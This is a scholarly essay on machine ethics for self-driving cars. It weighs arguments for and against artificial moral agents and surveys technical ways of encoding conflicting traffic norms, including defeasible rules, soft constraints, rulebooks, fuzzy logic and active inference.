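Some philosophers would rather keep moral reasoning out of machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that none of the reasons researchers give for building artificial moral agents is good enough. They define these agents as robots that reason morally about a situation without live human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They put the burden of proof on the people who want such machines, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They want engineers to build "safe robots" instead, and a car that gives a wobbling cyclist more room would presumably count as one.

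In 2021, the philosopher Formosa and the computer scientist Ryan answered them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*, with self-driving cars as their main example. They count what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent as an artificial moral agent, even if it isn't conscious and can reason ethically in only one domain. Their simplest example is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller group to maximise total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a crude version already, but they leave open whether anyone should.

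The counting car meets this low standard even though it can't tell a child from an adult. A car that drives far more considerately might fail it if its engineers had translated every moral consideration into distances and speeds before writing the code. So two people can agree completely about how a car should drive and still disagree about whether it is an AMA.

*Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten papers on such agents and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly advocated developing them. Two argued against it and seven took no side. A single reviewer found the papers by following citations, so the count is weak evidence about opinion in the field.

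### The usual reasons for moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. They are responding to a common claim among researchers that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into places where they can hurt people. If the potential for harm were enough, they reply, kettles and fridges would need moral reasoning too. One of their examples is a therapy dog in a care home. Nobody expects the dog to reason ethically, and its trainers just make sure that it is safe and reliable. Another is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the person who answered the phone.

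Formosa and Ryan accept that kettles and toasters don't need moral reasoning, but they think self-driving cars do. Corti works because there is a person to advise, but a car that has to brake in an emergency has no time to consult anyone. They therefore think that some dangerous machines need moral reasoning and others do not. This is a sensible correction, but it no longer has much to do with whether moral machines are inevitable. Waymo put driverless cars on the road without first settling whether they were moral agents.

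Preventing harm is the more serious reason, and it is Scheutz's. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that manufacturers made lawn mowers safer with guards and lift doors safer with sensors, and nobody suggested giving either of them a conscience. They also think the word "moral" misleads buyers, who may come to believe that a robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough in three sorts of case:

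- when doing nothing lets someone come to harm, as when a robot that would never push you into a river also fails to pull you out
- when one person's safety conflicts with another's
- when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine

In each case they add a condition: handing the judgement to a human must be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

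Their favourite example of conflicting safety is the unavoidable crash. They say the car has to make a moral choice by itself because it has to act at once. This conflicts with Lin's point that programmers have time to choose beforehand. Their own counting car illustrates Lin's point, because an engineer has already decided that numbers are what matters and the car only has to count.

Failure to help is a better example for the view that cars themselves need moral competence. A robotaxi might pass a man lying injured at the roadside. If it is designed only to avoid collisions, it will steer safely around him. Its designers could have programmed it to stop and alert a remote operator, but only if they had thought of this situation, and people can need help beside a road in many different ways.

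According to the argument from complexity, advanced robots need moral competence to govern themselves because they will do things their designers cannot predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such machines operate. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could not predict its next move, but this worried nobody because a bad move could only lose a game. Robbins later called a stricter version of this idea "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, is enveloped because it washes dishes inside a box, where it cannot hit anyone.

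Formosa and Ryan explain that, for cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and markings and no human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists. They object that people would then depend on more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that an animal or a broken-down car could still turn up inside. The first objection assumes that automated cars are safer, which has to be checked against crash data. If they are, keeping them in a box has a moral drawback of its own. The operating domains that companies use are a compromise, because they restrict the cars but still allow cyclists in.

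Both sides give public trust little weight as a reason to build artificial moral agents (AMAs). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. Designers can adopt a code of conduct and a process can be certified, but the public has little basis for trusting an algorithm that nobody can inspect. They also find it inconsistent to call a machine too unpredictable for fixed rules and then ask people to trust it. Formosa and Ryan concede that more autonomy can make a machine less predictable, and they treat trust as a reason neither for nor against AMAs in general.

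Some researchers hope that a moral machine would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser and will not start. They think the case shows how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan argue instead that the car fails her because it cannot take her danger into account. A self-driving car solves the problem through better engineering, since she does not need to drive, and this favours the safety camp. But a passenger could still tell a robotaxi to follow an ex-partner home, so the general worry about machines taking part in wrongdoing remains.

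Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say we can call machines better than people at moral judgement only if there is a standard of moral truth and we know what it is. They add that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan think they can make the case for machines without such a standard. A human driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a computer may have time to take moral considerations into account. They argue that a life-and-death choice is better when those considerations inform it. They also reply that people can still practise their moral skills on one another.

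If time to think is what makes a choice better, however, designers are better placed to choose, because they have much more of it than the car does. The car's advantage is that it can detect the tree and the child.

The last common reason given for building moral machines is that trying to do so teaches us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because emotion and irrelevant circumstances influence how people judge, and ethical theories leave these influences out. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical ethics. Its creators say it extracted a principle from experts' judgements that nobody had stated before. Even if it did, that is a reason to do laboratory research, which doesn't require putting the result in a self-driving car.

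Of the seven reasons, complexity and preventing harm support the functional claim most strongly. Both depend on the fact that designers cannot keep unexpected events off the road. The other five give a carmaker little reason to act.

### Acting for the right reasons

A different argument would apply even to a machine that always behaved well. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser directed it at autonomous weapons, and John Danaher, also a philosopher, reconstructs part of it in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). They begin with rules:

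1. To exercise moral judgement, a machine would need that judgement in the form of a code, an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement cannot be put in that form.
3. So the machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying a moral code mechanically will sometimes seem wrong, however subtle the code is. The car that waits for hours behind a broken-down vehicle because it isn't allowed to cross a solid line is such a case.

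Danaher disputes the first premise, arguing that programmers need not write the principles down because a machine can infer its own from large numbers of sample cases. This reply has become much stronger since 2015, because some companies now train a single network on human driving and write few driving rules by hand. But if what the network has learned cannot be written down, nobody can read it through to check it.

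The argument also creates a problem for the design-only claim. If no list of rules can capture moral judgement, then even designers with excellent judgement cannot capture it in rules for the car. They can only install a code in advance, and McDowell argues that the code will go wrong somewhere. People who use this argument against moral machines therefore need either a human who can step in or a very good way for the car to abandon the drive.

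Purves and his colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on rules. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A car makes an empirical mistake if it takes a child for a bin bag, a practical mistake if it brakes too late, and a moral mistake if it gives the wrong considerations priority. Machines may well make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Even so, they argue, a machine never acts *for* the right reasons, because it does not take anything to be a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom most of us would be uneasy about sending into battle even if he shot only legitimate targets.

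Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that picks the wrong one 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier. Purves and his colleagues partly agree, treating the lack of right reasons as a strong objection that other considerations can outweigh. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that because real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, a machine that cannot act for the wrong reason may be preferable to a person who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

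Both replies work better for cars than for weapons. A car's job is not to kill anyone, and a cyclist gets the same metre and a half of space whether it comes from concern or from a cost function. Some drivers pass cyclists closely out of spite, and a planner has no spite. (A network trained on those drivers might still copy the gap.)

The demand for reasons is still partly right. Suppose a car slows down for children only because its training data contained many children near schools, where the speed limit is low. It will look considerate outside a school but fail to slow for a child on a country road. Engineers should care a great deal about this flaw, and they can detect it by testing the car with children in different places. This tests the car's reason-responsiveness, but a car can pass without any inner appreciation of why children matter.

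#### Whether behaviour is enough

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that our practices of holding people responsible require only reliable behaviour. The paper builds on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through the practices of blame, resentment, praise and gratitude. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and he may keep his word next time. The sting gives him a reason to avoid resentment, but this is different from the moral reason he ignored, because the sting is not what made breaking the promise wrong.

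Gogoshin argues that blame mostly trains people to behave. Because nobody can observe people's motives, we cannot base blame on them directly, so we base it on the capacity to comply reliably with a community's norms. A robot with that capacity would be a morally responsible agent by the standard we already apply to one another. Gogoshin does not claim that it would have full moral autonomy or the rights of a being that can suffer.

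Gogoshin's conclusion is about responsibility, so it answers Purves and his colleagues only indirectly. They could accept everything Gogoshin says about our practices and still say that good conduct without the right reasons lacks something. The account also fits people better than cars in one respect. Blame changes the man in the bar because he minds it, whereas a car changes when engineers retrain it, and the engineers are the ones who mind the blame. *Moral zombies*, a paper against treating algorithms as moral agents, suggests that we may never manage to build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent. But a car only needs to match a decent driver reliably on the roads where it operates, though even that is a demanding standard.

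The two positions can fit together. In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, Gibea and Uszkai (2026) agree that a car cannot act for the right reasons, since it has no moral character or lifetime of experience. They still want cars to have a "functional" version of phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which is the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. This would let cars make decisions that depend on context and draw on experience. For example, a driver in Bucharest has to pull away quickly when the light turns green, but a wise driver from Bucharest who visits Thessaloniki notices the many mopeds and scooters there and drives more gently.

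So even if the argument from right reasons is sound, it counts against the agency claim but not the functional claim, since someone can want a car to notice scooters without believing that it cares about their riders.

### The coffee machine

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues that a self-driving car does not deliberate morally when it chooses a path, but still concludes that its software needs moral limits. Machines have no semantics, the paper argues, because they manipulate symbols and numbers while the people who program and use them supply the meaning. An image labelled "cat" teaches a machine nothing about real cats. Dignity and justice are harder still for a machine to learn, because people understand them through history, education and reflection on how to live.

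They stop short of the design-only claim because they see an important difference between a machine that responds to a command and one that acts unprompted. An ordinary coffee machine delivers coffee when someone puts in a coin. They imagine another that takes no coins. Customers stand in front of it looking hopeful, and its program determines who gets a cup. After a while, people notice that it often serves young men and never serves old women.

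The machine runs an algorithm that has no concept of women or age, but its customers can see the pattern as discrimination, and they would be right to complain. Evans and colleagues call it a "spontaneously acting machine", meaning only that its actions originate in the machine. They think nobody should release such a machine among people without building in limits on the harm it can do. A self-driving car is also a spontaneously acting machine. If its sensors detected short pedestrians later than tall ones, it would brake later for children even if it had no opinion about them.

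They then separate two kinds of ethics. *Structural ethics* covers the design of the system and the conduct of the people around it, including transparency, privacy and accountability. A manufacturer that hides the limits of its cars violates structural ethics. *Tactical ethics* covers what the machine itself does when it cannot satisfy everyone's claims. If the coffee machine has one dose of sugar left and must choose between a thirsty customer and someone with dangerously low blood sugar, making the machine more transparent won't determine who should get it. The equivalent for a car is a risky manoeuvre that sets the passenger's safety against a pedestrian's.

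For the tactical part, human experts study the operating domain in advance and list the morally relevant facts, such as whether a person is the car's passenger. The planner then weighs people's claims using Ethical Valence Theory. The aim is for the car to behave *as if* it were a moral agent wherever society would expect one.

Evans and colleagues are wrong to leave normal driving to structural ethics because they think a car can then satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Even an overtaking manoeuvre that hurts nobody divides risk and delay between the cyclist and everyone else. They themselves mention lower speeds past cyclists as an extra constraint for ordinary roads. Someone has to weigh that speed against the delay, which is a small tactical question that the car faces throughout the day.

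Their view mostly restates the functional claim, although the title and the insistence that morality exists only in human eyes suggest a rejection of it. They want the car to recognise a morally important fact while it drives, weigh one person's claim against another's and limit the harm, all without being a moral agent. These would be working counterparts of moral abilities. They side with the design-only claim on the list, since humans draw it up beforehand and the method gives the car no way to add to it.

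Part of the disagreement is about the word "decision". *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* argues that people use it both for what a driver does and for what a planner computes, and so misunderstand each other. One side describes the car as a superior decision-maker that will save lives and the other as one with a dangerous moral blind spot, though both descriptions could be true of the same car.

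### What cars cannot do, and what they should not

Claims about what machines cannot do often become outdated. Soon after the Moral Machine results appeared, the computer scientist John McDermid wrote in The Conversation that it was "actually impossible" for a self-driving car to make a moral decision with current technology. McDermid argued that these cars used narrow AI, built for one task, while moral judgement would require general AI, as would conversing, enjoying music and finding things funny. McDermid expected general AI to take several decades, if it ever came.

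By 2026 that forecast looks poor. Language models converse about almost anything and will produce a moral verdict on any case a user describes. Some of this technology is already in cars, including Waymo's. Models also now learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it about the social context of actions, so the claim by Evans and her colleagues that the data fed to machines leave out this context is outdated too. A current model can infer from a picture of a ball rolling into a street that a child may be about to follow.

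None of this shows that a car can make moral decisions well. Libert and colleagues found that a language model's verdict changed with the wording of the case, and such a model should not choose between a pedestrian and a passenger. A car also has to work from sensor data, with the gaps that Hölzer described. The vision-language model in Waymo's design is the slower of its two components, so it is less useful in the last half-second before a crash. The remaining question is whether a machine that can produce a sensible moral verdict can do so reliably, in time, and from camera data.

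The claim that machines have no semantics is harder to test. The newest models have some semantics if the word means being able to connect a ball with a child. If it means understanding what a child is in the way a parent does, no driving test will settle whether machines have it, but engineers can design the car without knowing the answer.

McDermid also argued that a car could not make a judgement that even the most moral human would have no time to make. That does not follow, because human reaction times do not limit a computer. The article's moral argument has held up better, because progress in AI does not affect it. Even if a car could one day work out whose life to save, McDermid did not think we should let it decide, or that any survey, however large, should set the value of a life.

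*When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Hubert Etienne argues that cars should leave ethical decisions to their human drivers. One of his reasons is that autonomous systems are not moral agents, so the chain of responsibility breaks when they decide. Another is that adding up millions of quick, uninformed answers, as the Moral Machine does, cannot produce moral knowledge, because people are supposed to reason and argue about ethics, not vote on it. This second reason is a fair objection to using the Moral Machine as a rulebook, but it does not apply to designers who do the reasoning themselves.

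Leaving the decision to the driver is an odd recommendation for a car without a driver. It amounts to opposing such cars, and Etienne also disputes the main argument for them, that they would save lives. Etienne argues that the money could feed starving people instead, and that automated cars would kill some people whom human drivers would have spared, so they would change who survives as well as how many. Etienne adds that if the cars' decisions undermine the value of individuals, they wrong a huge number of people every day.

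Rigley finds this part of the paper less compelling, with good reason. The argument about money would count against most research, as Formosa and Ryan say of a similar objection to AMAs. Airbags have killed a few people who would otherwise have lived, but we still say they save lives because they reduced total deaths. The last argument is more interesting, but it depends on how the cars decide. The designers would choose whether a fleet gave everyone equal consideration, and one that did would not undermine anyone's value.

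### Judging in advance

Gibea and Uszkai describe a junction in Bucharest where the road widens from three lanes to four. At rush hour, drivers in the second and third lanes both want to move into the new fourth lane, and there is no rule for who goes first. Some drivers in the third lane think those in the second are jumping the queue, so they block them. After several years, the authorities put up a barrier to control the third lane.

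Several people could decide, at different times, what a driverless taxi should do at that junction. An engineer who knew about the junction could write a rule before the taxi went to Bucharest. A remote operator could advise the car while it sat in the queue. The company could study a few hundred jams and update the whole fleet, and the city could do what it eventually did. On the first morning, without a rule or an available operator, the car would have to decide by itself.

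Both sides need the car to see that a woman on a crossing walks with a stick. They disagree over whether the designers or the car should decide that her frailty matters. Designers can decide this in advance, as they can for most things that happen often. They also get better at it with experience, because a lesson from one car can reach every other car overnight, which has never been possible for human drivers. The claim that only designers need moral judgement therefore becomes more plausible with each million miles driven, although when a new situation first arises, someone is in the road before designers have learned from it.

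If McDowell is right, self-driving cars will always meet some situations that their designers did not foresee. Whether moral judgement can be left entirely to designers then depends on whether they can specify a fallback, such as stopping, that is tolerable almost anywhere. If they cannot, the car must judge for itself when the fallback would make things worse, as stopping on a railway crossing would.

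## Following traffic norms that conflict or have exceptions

Designers can settle a norm in advance only if they can write it in a form that a planner can use. Traffic law is short, public and more precise than most law, which should make it easier to write this way. Dutch traffic law, for example, consists mainly of concrete instructions about who gives way, where to drive and what each sign requires, but a car that stored the full text would still lack much of what a Dutch driver knows.

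### What a list of traffic rules leaves out

Some terms in traffic rules are vague. Dutch drivers must keep to the right as much as possible, which cannot mean driving against the kerb. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. An engineer can calculate the stopping distance as v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking rate. At 50 km/h, gentle braking of 3 m/s² takes about 32 metres and firm braking of 5 m/s² about 19. If the car is 25 metres from the light, whether it must stop depends on how hard a reasonable driver would brake, and the law gives no figure. Drivers must also give way to people who move with difficulty, so the car has to notice signs such as a walking stick or an uneven walk.

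Some exceptions to traffic rules are unwritten. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides the specific rules whenever obeying one would create a danger, but nobody has a complete list of those occasions. Developers can't solve this by making the car extremely cautious, because the article also bans impeding traffic. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic queued behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety, but state law forbids driving so slowly that you block normal traffic.

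Traffic rules also conflict, and Dutch law specifies which rule takes precedence in many cases. Temporary signs override permanent ones, traffic lights override priority signs, and a police officer's instructions override both, so a driver must stop on a junction if an officer orders it, even though another rule forbids blocking junctions. Courts have to settle other conflicts. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that drivers who are pulling out, reversing or changing lanes must give way to all other traffic, regardless of the ordinary priority rules. This requirement comes from a court decision, so a car programmed with only the regulations would lack it.

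Drivers also follow customs that no statute contains. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) describe American drivers rolling through four-way stops, exceeding the speed limit by a few miles per hour, and using the shoulder to get around a car waiting to turn left. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for everyone else to stop completely.

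Customs also differ from place to place. For *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) interviewed a social scientist who compared cyclists in the Netherlands and California. A Dutch cyclist usually keeps going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, but in California this could seem improper or even immoral. Another expert they interviewed warned that a car should expect bad local habits at roundabouts without copying them. A car that is sensitive to norms must therefore distinguish customs from bad habits, which it can't do just by counting how many people do something.

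Logicians have tools for exceptions and conflicts. A *defeasible* rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. For a van parked in the lane, an engineer could write:

- r₁: solid line ⇒ crossing is forbidden
- r₂: lane blocked and opposing lane clear ⇒ crossing is permitted
- r₂ ranks above r₁

If the software detects only the solid line, it concludes that the car may not cross. When it also detects the van and a clear lane, r₂ defeats r₁ and the software withdraws that conclusion. If an officer signals the car to stay where it is, a third rule can defeat r₂. Engineers could instead write each exception into the rule itself, but they would then have to rewrite the rule whenever they discovered a new exception.

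*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by Bhuiyan that encodes Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of this kind. Bhuiyan simulated a number of overtaking scenarios and had domain experts interpret them, to check whether the system could tell when it was safe to overtake. A separate model of the environment supplied the facts. That division is sensible, but it leaves the difficult task of perceiving whether, for example, the opposing lane is clear outside the logic. A verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden" also doesn't indicate how serious a violation is, so it gives a planner little help when every option breaks some rule but some violations are far worse than others.

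### Constraints and costs

Gerdes and Thornton, engineers at Stanford, approach the problem from control theory. They compare a planner's fixed constraints to duties in deontology, and its weighted costs to consequentialism.

A self-driving car arguably needs both costs, which its planner weighs against each other, and constraints, which its path must satisfy. If engineers give a collision with a pedestrian a cost a million times higher than that of a sharp turn of the wheel, the optimisation can behave badly and produce abrupt, rapidly changing commands. The numbers also obscure a priority that is really absolute. But if engineers turn every rule into a constraint, the car will sooner or later reach a situation in which no path satisfies them all, and the planner will have no solution while the car is still moving.

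A common remedy is the *soft constraint*. Let g(τ) measure how far path τ goes over the line. A hard constraint requires g(τ) ≤ 0. The soft version adds a slack variable s, which is never negative, and has the planner minimise

J(τ) + ρs, subject to g(τ) ≤ s.

With a high penalty ρ, the car stays on its side of the line unless doing so is impossible or has extreme drawbacks. Giving constraints different penalties ranks them. Gerdes and Thornton suggest a ranking modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else. They based it on what the car might hit rather than on injuries because a car can classify objects much more easily than it can predict how badly someone will be hurt.

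They would treat most traffic laws as soft constraints, with a penalty for breaking them, as human drivers already seem to. In their simulations, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, making the obstacle larger for everyone behind. If the boundaries are soft and the penalty for crossing the centre line is low, as in a passing zone, the car goes round on the left. If the other lane is too dangerous, it can use the shoulder. Where the car cannot see far enough to detect oncoming traffic in time, they would keep the penalty for crossing the centre line high, however much the passenger wants to move.

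Gerdes has since worked with Ford on whether its corporate policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes looks for the answer in the social contract between drivers, as set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretation of them. Engineers can take their priorities from that contract, but they still need a way to represent those priorities.

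### Rulebooks

Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane next to a solid centre line, and the opposing lane is clear. The car can wait for the van's driver to return, cross the line, or squeeze past on the inside along the edge of a busy cycle lane. With invented numbers, the options look like this:

| Option | Room the cyclist lacks (m) | Time in opposing lane (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
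| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A cost function might assign 1 penalty point per second of delay, 10 per second in the opposing lane and 100 per metre of missing room. Waiting then totals 60 points, crossing 25 and squeezing past the cyclist 70, so the car sensibly crosses. But if oncoming traffic fills the other lane and the van stays parked, squeezing past has the lowest total once the expected wait exceeds 70 seconds. Raising the penalty for missing room only postpones this, because a long enough delay will outweigh any finite penalty.

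Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a different structure in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (2019). A *realization* is one complete way that events could unfold. A rule is a function r that gives each realization x a number of zero or more. If r(x) = 0, nothing in x breaks the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations. Designers choose the measure for each rule, such as metres, seconds or the energy of an impact. For following distance, they could measure how far the gap falls short of the safe distance defined in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of caution and blame on the road.

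A rulebook is a set of such rules together with a priority order. The order can be partial, so designers may rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked. Realization x is at least as good as y if every rule on which x does worse is outranked by a rule on which x does better:

x ≼ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), some r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y).

The car could instead rank the cyclist's room first, the solid line second and delay last. A rule against collisions would rank above all three, but no option here breaks it. Crossing the line is then better than squeezing past, even though it breaks the line rule and takes longer, because it gives the cyclist more room. Waiting is better than squeezing past for the same reason. This solves the lunch problem, because avoiding delay, however long, can no longer justify giving the cyclist less room.

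However, waiting also ranks above crossing the line. Waiting delays the car by 60 seconds and crossing by only 5, but crossing puts the car over the line for 2 seconds, and not crossing the line takes priority over avoiding delay. Under a strict ranking with progress at the bottom, the length of the delay makes no difference, so even a tenth of a second over the line counts as worse than an afternoon's wait. If the van has broken down, the car will wait forever.

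#### Getting the car moving again

Swapping the last two rules lets the car pass the van, but the car would then also cross a solid line to pass any slow vehicle, even if this saved only one second.

Designers could instead leave the rules about crossing the line and about delay unranked, as a partial order allows. Squeezing past still ranks below both other options. Waiting and crossing become incomparable, since each is worse on one rule and neither makes up for it on a higher-ranked rule. This accurately reflects that nobody has decided how the two compare, but the car still has to do something. If the software takes the first option on its list, the choice depends on the arbitrary order of that list.

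A better repair merges the two rules into one, below the cyclist's room:

m = delay + λ × time in the opposing lane.

Waiting scores 60 and crossing scores 5 + 2λ, so the car crosses if λ is below 27.5. With λ = 10, it crosses when it predicts that the van will stay for a minute and waits when it predicts that the van will leave within 20 seconds. No value of λ makes the car squeeze past the cyclist. This is a weighted cost function again, but it covers only two things that designers are willing to trade against each other.

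Another repair is to add a rule against being stuck for more than 30 seconds, ranked below the rule about leaving the cyclist room and above the rule against crossing the line. The size of a violation is max(0, delay − 30), with the delay in seconds. Waiting for a minute violates the new rule by 30 seconds and crossing the line doesn't violate it, so the car crosses. If the van will move in 20 seconds, neither option violates the new rule, so the car waits to avoid crossing the line.

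Both repairs can fail in a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead. If it plans eight seconds at a time, it never predicts a delay longer than eight seconds, so the car again waits indefinitely. With the 30-second rule, engineers can fix this by counting the time already spent behind the van. That does not help with the merged rule, because past delay adds the same amount to both options. The merged rule needs a forecast of how much longer the van will stay. A person would expect a short wait if the driver is carrying a parcel to a door, and a long one if the bonnet is up. So even a well-ordered rulebook depends on the car recognising what kind of obstruction it has met.

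Censi and colleagues also describe how to refine a rulebook without undoing the preferences it already contains. Designers can rank rules that were unranked, merge rules of similar priority, or add new rules at the bottom. A company could therefore set the cyclist's priority for every city and let local teams decide how long a car should wait behind a van in Amsterdam or Boston.

### Norms that apply to a degree

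A rulebook measures how badly an outcome breaks a rule. When a rule uses vague terms, whether it applies can also be a matter of degree. For example, a cyclist may wobble slightly. A planner that must label every rider "steady" or "wobbling" will treat two nearly identical riders quite differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Fuzzy logic avoids this by letting a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to a norm for a care robot. When a person asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so if the person is dressed. If not, it should refuse unless the person is highly distressed.

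Being dressed becomes a score. In one of their examples, the user rates a dress at 1, a top at 0.4 and accessories at 0, and sets 0.8 as the level that counts as dressed. Someone in a sock and a hat reaches 0.23 and counts as undressed. Distress depends on age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each rule i links a combination of these, such as old age with high readings on the other three, to a typical level of distress Dᵢ. Its strength wᵢ is the truth value of its least satisfied condition. The robot then takes the weighted average

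D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the illustration, D* is 0.635, just above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is undressed but highly distressed.

The same arithmetic would work for passing distances. Suppose one rule gives a steady rider 1.5 metres and another gives a wobbling rider 2.5 metres. If a rider is steady to degree 0.7 and wobbling to degree 0.3, the weighted average is 1.8 metres. The gap widens smoothly as the wobble gets worse, which is the reason-responsive behaviour of a considerate driver.

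Assadi and Inverardi worked through a single example on paper and did not test a robot or a car. They also derived the 0.6 threshold from the same example they then used it to decide, so the result shows how the calculation works but not that it gives good answers. Fuzzy logic suits distances and speeds better than choices between two actions. A car can leave 1.8 metres instead of 1.5, but it either crosses a solid line or doesn't, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for a score such as 0.635. A car also has to represent both degrees of truth and probabilities, which are different. A rider who is wobbling to degree 0.3 is definitely wobbling a little, whereas a blurred shape with a 30% chance of being about to fall over may not be about to fall at all.

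### Crossing a solid line for a siren

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates driving in a very simplified form. A car has to move into the right-hand lane, which a solid line forbids and a dashed line allows. If an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, the car should get out of the way, even if that means crossing a solid line and being honked at by other drivers.

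Active inference is a theory from the life sciences in which an agent acts so that its observations match the ones it prefers, while reducing its uncertainty. The model is a POMDP, the framework that Roff expected cars to use, but with preferences over observations in place of a reward. The car favours the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*, which has two parts:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity.

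Risk is the gap between the observations that the car predicts under π and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly those observations would reveal the true state of the world. Constant and colleagues add that preferences depend on context. The car mildly prefers to end up in the right-hand lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers this in an emergency. It prefers not to honk in either context. The context is hidden, so the car has to infer it, starting from an 87.5% probability that conditions are normal. The siren is a good but imperfect clue to the context.

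The experiment had seven conditions of ten time steps each, which varied the lane line (full, dashed or changing) and whether there was an emergency. When the line was full and there was no siren, the car stayed in its lane, crossing only if the line later became dashed. When there was a siren, it crossed the full line even though this drew honking. Its confidence in its choice stayed low while the context was unclear and rose sharply when it crossed for the siren.

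The simulation shows that one mechanism can hold two conflicting norms and switch between them on a cue, without a separate rule for each combination. It does not test driving, since the road has only four locations and the car can only stay or steer. Constant and colleagues set the preferences by hand, and the car yields to the siren because they made that preference strong enough. They describe the result as a bespoke module for one kind of situation.

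In their model, the solid line also doesn't matter in itself, and only the prospect of honking keeps the car from crossing it. They suggest that a car could learn its preferences from how often people do things, and so pick up local norms, such as how strictly pedestrians in France and Germany obey red lights. But a car that learned the norm about solid lines only from other drivers' reactions might conclude that it doesn't apply on an empty road at night. Sometimes that would be right, as with the broken-down van, but crossing the line before a blind bend would be dangerous even with nobody there to honk.

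The care robot and the simulated car are both proofs of concept. Graded conditions help with vague terms, and context-dependent preferences help when a cue changes which norm matters. Neither technique supplies the priorities, so designers still have to decide where to get them.

### When experts would break the rule

Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, invited 35 experts who work on automated driving and interviewed 18 of them, twelve from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, traffic psychology, ethics and law.

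Each online interview was planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and only then showed a short video of a car behind a cyclist. A preprint of the study by Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) gives the description that accompanied the video. The car's passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its current speed. The cyclist is riding at half that speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, no safe passing zone is visible, and the opposite lane is empty. Experts said what they thought would happen and why, then ranked the interests of the cyclist, the passenger and the policymaker responsible for the lines.

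The researchers sorted the reasons from the opening questions into thirteen categories:

- rule compliance, safety, fairness and environmental impact
- social appropriateness, cultural adaptation, acceptance and interaction with other road users
- efficiency and comfort
- continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness

No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, but some categories have little support. For example, only one expert raised environmental impact in answer to those questions. The researchers also assigned each reason to a level, from moral values down to moment-by-moment control. Their independent judgements agreed well for moral reasons (a kappa of 0.77 for one pair of coders, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly better than chance for operational ones. They resolved the differences by discussion, but the levels are still less dependable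 than the list of reasons.

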